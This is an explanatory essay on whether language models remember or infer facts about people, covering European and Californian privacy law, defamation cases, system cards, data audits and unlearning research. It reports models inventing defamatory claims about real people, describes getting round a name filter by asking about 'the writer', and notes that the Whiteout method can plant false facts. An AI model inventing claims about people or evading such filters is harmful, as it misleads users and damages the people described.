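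The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its original position. Two people who attended the Cologne hearing told Pesch that the authority did so in court on May 22, 2025, although the minutes don't record what its representative said. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the authority used the EDPB's opinion as the standard for reviewing LLMoin, a text assistant for the city's civil servants.

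If a developer broke the law in training a model, the consequences also depend on whether the model contains personal data. The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, so the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use. If the model has retained personal data, authorities decide case by case whether it does, and another company that wants to use the model should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. The HmbBfDI thinks companies can hardly ever prove that the data was obtained lawfully for large language models, because most of their training data comes from the open internet.

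An amendment to the GDPR could change part of this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the narrower definition but supported changes to make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

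In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb objects to a new article, 88bis, in the member states' text. The group argues that the article would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI", even data about people who have never been its customers. People would keep their right to object, but noyb considers that too little protection. When the member states agreed their position, the European Parliament still had to settle its own before negotiations could start. If article 88bis became law as noyb reads it, companies would have even less need to ask for consent to training, but whether the finished model contains Alda's data would still depend on the old definition.

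### Inferred facts in European and Californian law

European law gives inferred facts much the same protection as stated ones. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, although they were only the examiner's opinion. The GDPR adds stricter rules for sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The court has applied these rules to data that reveal such facts only indirectly, as Pesch notes. If an employer's assistant infers from Alda's emails that she is pregnant, that inference is probably health data, even if no email mentions a pregnancy and the model only guessed.

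The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences, even if the business drew them from public records, which the act otherwise excludes. But an inference counts only if the business draws it to create a profile. A saved memory entry about a user's "urban professional lifestyle" fits this definition well, but a single answer about the writer of a pasted letter may not.

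California's right to deletion is narrower than its right of access because it covers information that a business collected from the person. If Alda lived in California, she could ask a chat company to delete what she had typed, but the act would give her a much weaker claim to have it delete a profile it copied from her handball club's website or a conclusion it drew itself.

California has also taken a position on whether models contain personal information. Since January 2025, the act has listed AI systems that can output personal information among the forms that such information can take. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who wrote a bill on the subject, responded to the Hamburg authority's 2024 paper by calling it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that models store private data. The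 Californian wording raises the same difficulty as the EDPB's test because it refers to what a system can output, and a model can output a correct guess as well as a remembered fact.

### Why erasure doesn't stop inference

The GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their data in certain circumstances. For similar requests to search engines, a person submits the address of a page, and if the company agrees, the page no longer appears in searches for that person's name. Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals, according to figures that Staufer cites. A fact inside a language model has no address to submit, so Staufer developed his test of true facts against false ones to find out which facts about a person a model has stored, as a first step toward removing them.

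Suppose a company grants Alda's request, removes every page about her from its training data and trains a new model. If a friend then pastes in her letter, the new model will name Reykjavík as easily as the old one, because the clues are a well-known church and pond, and Alda can't ask a company to erase information about those. Models could even infer details about SynthPAI's users, who were invented and so had no personal data to erase.

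Erasure is more useful for details that nobody can infer or guess, such as Alda's phone number. It also protects her against strangers who don't have her letter. But it has to cover every copy, and it comes too late for models that other people have already downloaded. Pesch warns that when a website deletes a page at someone's request, a model trained on the page may still be able to reproduce its contents, which undermines the erasure. Like erasure, unlearning methods at best affect only recall, not inference.

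A company can instead block the answer. According to the HmbBfDI, the LLMoin assistant handles objections, corrections and erasure requests through a deny list in the software around the model. A filter that blocks statements about Alda works the same way whether the model has remembered, inferred, guessed or invented them. Pesch considers filters a reasonable remedy in some cases, partly because removing one person's data from a model may make other people's data easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues found this effect with email addresses.

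But a filter has to recognize whom an answer is about. It may miss a misspelled name or block answers about another Alda Ketilsdóttir. A user who knows who wrote the letter can get around the filter by deleting her name and asking where "the writer" grew up. And if the company has published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. To prevent an inference from her letter, Alda would have to stop whoever has the letter from analyzing it, so she needs a right against her employer or her friend more than a right against the developer.

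### Repeating, inferring and inventing a falsehood

An assistant might falsely claim that Alda lost her license, and the error could arise in three ways. A newspaper in the training data may have printed it, and the model repeats it. The user may have pasted in a report about a clinic that lost its license while Alda worked there, and the model wrongly infers that she lost hers. Or the model may have invented it. A patient who reads the answer and cancels an appointment can't tell which of these happened.

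Under American defamation law, Alda would have to show that the company communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else and was at fault. She would usually also need evidence of harm. To prove fault, a private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a false claim that ChatGPT made up about the radio host Mark Walters. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages from the complaint that he pasted in. When he gave it only a link, it first replied that it couldn't open the page, then produced a summary in which Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the story was false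 and didn't publish it.

On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the rest of the conversation. It also found that Walters had shown neither negligence nor the greater fault that the law requires for a public figure, and that he had no damages to recover. The chat is good evidence that ChatGPT invented the claim, because its summary was right when the text was in the context and wrong when it wasn't. But proving the source more precisely would not have helped Walters, because the court's reasons concerned how a reader would take the summary, OpenAI's precautions and the lack of harm. The ruling offers little guidance for a case where readers believe the claim and act on it.

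Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that in a lawsuit it filed against Google in 2025. Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts because of the claim. The most likely explanation is that the model wrongly inferred the claim from search results that mentioned both the attorney general's lawsuit and Wolf River. Google could test this by rerunning the search with and without those pages. If this explanation is right, deleting Wolf River from the model's training data would not have prevented the error.

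In the third case, ChatGPT mixed true facts with invented crimes. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked it about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the false claim and adjust its model, and to fine the company.

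The correct details make the story more damaging, because people who know Holmen would recognize him in it. But they are weaker evidence that the model had stored facts about him, since about 4% of Norwegians live in Trondheim and an invented story about a Norwegian father has to include some town and some number of children. The details are less likely to all be right by chance than any one of them is, but a proper test would be to ask the model the same question about comparable Norwegians and count how often the details matched.

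Holmen's complaint rests on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Unlike Walters, he doesn't have to prove that anyone else read the claim or that OpenAI was negligent to establish an inaccuracy. Pesch applies the principle to false statements whatever their source, including errors a model copies from its training data and claims it invents about people who never appeared in that data.

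None of these cases clearly involves a falsehood a model had learned from a published page. In such a case, the developer could blame the newspaper, but American law generally holds people responsible for defamatory statements they repeat. The developer's fault might depend mostly on what it did after a warning. If Alda sent the developer the newspaper's correction and the assistant was still repeating the error a year later, the developer would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

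### How a court accepted proof of memorization

The clearest judicial finding that a language model had memorized something comes from a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled mostly for GEMA, though the ruling could be appealed.

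The court compared the outputs with the lyrics, which had been in the training data, and concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored as probabilities. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the company's argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts.

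The court reasoned much as researchers do in an extraction test, except that it already knew the lyrics were in the training data. The same reasoning could work for Alda's phone number but not for her home town, which is too easy to guess.

The Munich court's finding about storage is relevant to data protection, but it doesn't settle whether weights contain personal data. The Hamburg authority had argued that they can't, because they hold only relationships between fragments of text, and the court rejected a similar argument about lyrics. But the court was applying copyright law's definition of a copy. Whether the weights contain information relating to Alda is a separate legal question, and the answer could be yes even if they contain no sentence about her.

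### Whether the source should matter

One view is that the law should ignore where a claim came from, since Alda loses the same patients whether the model remembered, inferred or invented it. Requiring her to prove the source would also favor the developer, which has the training data, the weights and often the record of the conversation. Invented claims are hard to tell from memorized ones without the training data, as Pesch points out, and falsehoods in that data make it harder. Pesch wants developers and companies that use their models to support their claims about privacy risks with research, because the GDPR makes them responsible for showing that they comply.

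The opposing argument is that a remedy works only if it fits the cause of the error. If the model learned the error from a newspaper, the newspaper should correct its article, and the developer should remove the old version from its training data and block the claim until it has a new model. If the error came from a muddled search result, the company that runs the search product has to change how it selects or summarizes pages. If the model invented the claim, there is no document to remove, and the developer has to make the model more likely to answer "I don't know". A developer is also more to blame if it ignored ten complaints about a stored falsehood than if its model misread a confusing report that a user had pasted in.

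Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. An order to stop repeating a false claim about Alda requires proof only that the claim is false and that the assistant makes it. The source of the claim matters when a court decides who should pay and what they must change. At that point, it is reasonable to expect the developer to find the source, because the developer can search its training data, rerun the conversation without the pasted text and inspect the model, while Alda can do little more than ask the assistant again.

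## Measuring privacy risk in safety evaluations

To measure how much a model reveals about people, a developer has to know whether its answers come from memory or inference. Suppose an evaluator gives a model interviews with 1,000 celebrities and asks where each one grew up. The model answers correctly for 90% of them, and the evaluator reports that it is very good at inferring home towns. But the model may have recognized the celebrities' names and recalled the towns, in which case it could do much worse on an interview with someone it knows nothing about.

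A test on invented people, such as SynthPAI's Reddit users, can measure inference but not whether a model has memorized real people's data. Even a model that had memorized every phone number on the web would score no higher for it.

Confusing memory with inference can also lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the developer removes the celebrities' pages from the training data, and the model's score falls from 90% to 60%. If the remaining 60% comes from inference, someone who has a private person's letters can still use the model to learn as much from them as before.

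### What the 2026 system cards measure

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Its table of contents includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's own welfare, but no test of whether the model memorizes personal data or infers facts about individuals. It also lists no test of whether the model can identify authors from their writing, although SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) had reported Kelsey Piper's experiment in April.

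The closest tests concern misuse. In one group, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who tries to get help with tracking and surveillance over several turns. Another group has 16 scenarios about influence operations, including profiling dissidents and activists. The score is the share of conversations in which the model behaves appropriately throughout. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance when tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives a model).

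These tests measure whether a model is willing to help. A model passes if it refuses to locate an activist, even if it has memorized the address, and fails if it complies, even if it makes the address up. The card also covers factual questions that the model answers without looking anything up. These test recall, but a correct answer counts in the model's favor, whereas a privacy test would count a correctly recalled home address against it.

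The evaluations in the card do include some controls. Anthropic pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects to check that the model doesn't refuse too often. It also runs the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose questions are about people in short invented scenes. Only some scenes contain the answer, so the benchmark can detect a model that answers from a stereotype when the scene leaves the answer out. A similar comparison would be useful for privacy, but none of the tests in the contents list compares people in the training data with similar people outside it.

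OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, but no heading in its first nine chapters mentions privacy or memorization. Its chapter on "challenging prompts" may include requests for personal data, but that chapter, too, is about how safely the model responds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a similar outline. OpenAI formally tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 seems to have kept the earlier structure, judging by the chapters covered in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

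Companies may run privacy tests that they don't publish, but without published results, outsiders can't compare how much different models have memorized about private people. Developers can publish at least some of these results, as Google did in its PaLM 2 report, which includes tests for planted records.

### More than a million people in one model

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined a much larger sample of what a commercial model says about people. They analyzed GPTKB, a database of 100 million statements that four of them had helped collect from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for just over $14,000. A program asked the model for facts about one subject, then asked about the names in its answer, and so on. About 1.2 million of the subjects were people. ChatGPT replied that it didn't "know" any individuals when the researchers asked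 how many it knew.

They then searched for sensitive details by the name of the attribute:

| Attribute | People with an entry |
|---|---|
| Gender | 270,694 |
| Religion | 81,675 |
| Ethnicity | 49,799 |
| Sexual orientation | 4,594 |
| Net worth | 2,253 |
| Disability | 1,273 |
| Phone number | 2 |
| Email address | 1 |
| Address | 0 |

Ghosh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model's knowledge is well filtered and has almost no sensitive content, because some of the entries are false. Religion does appear mostly for people such as bishops and rabbis, and disability for people such as Paralympic athletes. But when another model checked a sample of statements against search results, it judged 74.2% of those about people true and 19.3% false. If the 19.3% rate applied to statements about sexual orientation, the database would contain false claims about nearly 900 people.

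The audit also can't show what GPT-4.1 has stored about private people. The program could find Alda only if the model mentioned her in an answer about something else, such as her handball club. A model asked for general facts about a person may leave out a phone number it would give if asked directly. Even direct questions can miss stored facts. The researchers took 100 marriages that the database recorded for only one spouse and asked the model about the other spouse. It named that person's partner only 9% of the time.

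The audit also doesn't separate recall from guessing. A model can often guess gender, and sometimes religion, from a name. Comparing the entries with the model's answers about invented people with similar names would help. Ghosh and colleagues caution that their analysis gives no formal privacy guarantee and differs from research on extraction attacks.

### Which remedy works on which source

Once a developer knows the source of an answer, it can rule out some remedies:

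| Remedy | Effect on recall | Effect on inference from a pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates from training data | Weakens it | None |
| Filtering personal data before training | Prevents it for the records caught | None |
| Unlearning | Weakens it, often with side effects | None intended |
| Removing clues from the text | Little, if the name remains | Weakens it |
| Refusal training | Hides the answer | Hides the answer |
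| Output filter | Blocks the answer | Blocks the answer |

Removing duplicates helps because models memorize repeated records much more strongly, but a program that looks for identical passages won't remove five differently worded articles about Alda. Based on their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues also recommend training on more data overall, so that each sensitive record makes up a smaller share, and placing sensitive records early in training. Early placement has limited use, since a developer that can identify the sensitive records could usually leave them out. Anthropic's card reports that the company removed duplicates and filtered its training data, but that part of the card doesn't include a measurement of how much personal information the model memorized anyway.

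Refusal training and output filters work whether the model remembers a fact or infers it, but they don't remove remembered facts from the weights. Refusal rates also vary by product. On single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 avoided giving harmful help 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with claude.ai's. In the author-identification tests, the same model also refused at very different rates in Claude Code and through the API. An evaluator who tests only the consumer app could therefore report a lower risk than a developer's customers face.

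A model with web search can also look up information about a person. Removing published papers from the training data, for example, wouldn't protect the interviewed scientists in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, because the model can find the papers online.

### Unlearning in the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They split the invented biographies that each appeared 256 times in the training data into two halves. The methods had to make the model forget one half and leave the other intact.

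The researchers measured how often the model chose the right ending for a biography, given the preceding text. The model should do no better on the biographies to forget than its twin, which had never trained on any of them. It should still do as well as before on the ones to keep.

No method lowered accuracy on the biographies to forget without also lowering it on the ones to keep, though SatImp came closest. During unlearning, the methods also trained on general encyclopaedia text to preserve the model's other knowledge. Replacing that text with the biographies to keep didn't change the overall pattern, and the other two methods did worse.

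If a company used such a method on Alda's profile, it might also damage what the model knows about her teammates. But the experiment is a hard case, because all the biographies follow one template and 256 copies is far more than most private people would have. Pages about real people vary more in wording, which might make it easier to remove one person's information from the model without affecting what it knows about others.

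### Overwriting a true fact with a false one

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a stored fact instead of erasing it. To hide a person's birthday, the method picks a false date. The model itself then writes about ten sentences that give this date in different ways, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them. For home addresses, the method invents a place and checks that it doesn't exist, so that the false address doesn't lead anyone to a stranger's home.

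The researchers tested birthdays, email addresses and home addresses on seven models, using 21 public figures and 29 invented people, and asked for each fact 100 times. Before the facts were overwritten, the six open models gave the true value in 88 to 99.9% of answers on average. Afterwards they never did. The models' scores on reasoning tests barely changed, even after the researchers overwrote 500 birthdays. Several attacks also failed. In one, the researchers retrained a model on the true details of four of the five protected people, but the fifth person's detail didn't return.

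The comparison with other methods is less convincing. Two unlearning methods and refusal training also hid every fact but badly damaged the models. After refusal training, Llama 3.2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 0.71 to 0.02, probably because the model had learned to refuse most questions. But Ha and colleagues ran these methods without the extra training text that normally protects a model's other abilities, because Whiteout doesn't need it. This makes the alternatives look worse than they might be in practice.

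The evidence for real personal data is also narrow. In a first measurement, Llama 3.2 gave consistent email addresses in 58% of its answers about public figures and consistent home addresses in 54%. The researchers treated this as leakage, but a model can guess or invent the same address every time. In the main experiment, they first fine-tuned models that gave inconsistent addresses to teach them made-up ones. The evidence about facts learned in the original training therefore comes mostly from famous people's birthdays.

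None of the attacks gave the model a document about the person. If Whiteout changed the birthday a model gives for Alda, and a friend then pasted in Alda's letter about turning 40 last Tuesday, the model might still work out the real date. The method also makes a model state something false about a real person, which seems at odds with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. People can use it for purposes other than privacy too. Ha and colleagues used five sentences to make two open models place the White House in Salt Lake City.

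### A complete test of one claim

Suppose a user pastes in a letter from Alda about her sore knees and asks what position she played in handball. The letter doesn't say, but it mentions a penalty she stopped. The assistant correctly answers "goalkeeper". It is easier to test whether the assistant remembered or inferred her position than her home town, because handball has seven positions and her name gives no clue to which one she played.

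A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Rule out hidden context. The tester queries the model through the API from an unrelated account, with no search, saved memory or system prompt, and keeps a copy of everything sent.
2. Fix the question and the scoring. The model chooses from the seven positions, in random order, and answers each prompt 100 times. The score is the share of answers that say "goalkeeper". The tester counts refusals separately, since they don't show that the model lacks the information.
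3. Remove the text and ask about Alda by name alone.
4. Restore the letter and replace her name with a similar one that the model doesn't know.
5. Repeat the questions, with and without the letter, for 199 invented Icelandic women. Their names combine real first names and surnames, and the tester discards any combination that turns up in a web search.
6. Search the training data for Alda if it is open, or ask the developer to do so.
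7. State the source that the results support, with the error rate.

The scores for the four kinds of prompt show where the answer came from. These are invented examples, in which a model without any information says "goalkeeper" 12% of the time:

| Source | Alda, with letter | Alda, no letter | Other names, with letter | Other names, no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from her name | 90% | 90% | 12% | 12% |
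| Inference from the letter | 90% | 12% | 90% | 12% |
| Guess | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Recall and inference | 86% | 60% | 70% | 12% |
| Recall that needs both name and letter | 90% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the model says "goalkeeper" for almost everybody, guessing will produce four high scores instead of four low ones. The result in the last row could occur if the model has stored Alda's position only weakly and needs the details in the letter to retrieve it.

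If the real scores are 93%, 14%, 91% and 12%, they look like inference, but 14% is slightly more than 12%, so the tester checks whether Alda's name made a difference. Without the letter, 61 of the 199 invented names score 14% or more. The conformal test gives p = (1 + 61) / 200 = 0.31, so there is no evidence of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Adding the letter raises the score for all 199 names, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

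The letter might still have led the model to its answer by revealing who wrote it, even under another name. To check, the tester changes the sentence about the penalty so that Alda scored it instead of stopping it. If the share of "goalkeeper" answers falls from 91% to 10%, the model was relying on that sentence. If it stays near 91%, the model may have recognized Alda or found another clue.

The tester can now report that the model inferred Alda's position from the sentence about the penalty, and that a test with a 1% false positive rate found no recall from her name. To interpret the second finding, the tester needs to estimate how often the test misses a stored fact. If the training data is open, the tester can run the same test on 40 equally obscure players whose positions appear in that data. If the test detects recall for only 8 of them, either it misses some stored facts or the model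 never memorized most of the 40 positions. In both cases, the negative result for Alda would be weak evidence about whether her profile was in the training data.

Suppose instead that Alda's score without the letter is 64% and no invented name scores above 35%. Then p = 1 / 200 = 0.005, and the tester can report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. If the other names score 91% with the letter, the model can also infer the answer. It could then still infer the answer from her letter if her profile were deleted from the training data, and still recall it if the letter were kept out of the chat.

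A search of the training data could explain the recall. It might find Alda Ketilsdóttir's player profile, or it might find another goalkeeper with the same name, in which case the model has remembered the wrong woman. For most commercial models, only the developer can run this search. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's privacy documentation doesn't specify the sources of Claude 4's training data.

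A developer could use the same procedure to produce a figure for a system card. It could recruit 1,000 private people who appear in its training data and 1,000 similar people who don't, and ask each for a short unpublished text about themselves. It would estimate recall by prompting the model with only a name and comparing its accuracy on the two groups. Adding the second group's texts to the prompts, with their names replaced, and measuring how much accuracy improves would estimate inference. The developer could then repeat both measurements after removing duplicates from the training data or training the model to refuse, to see which changed.
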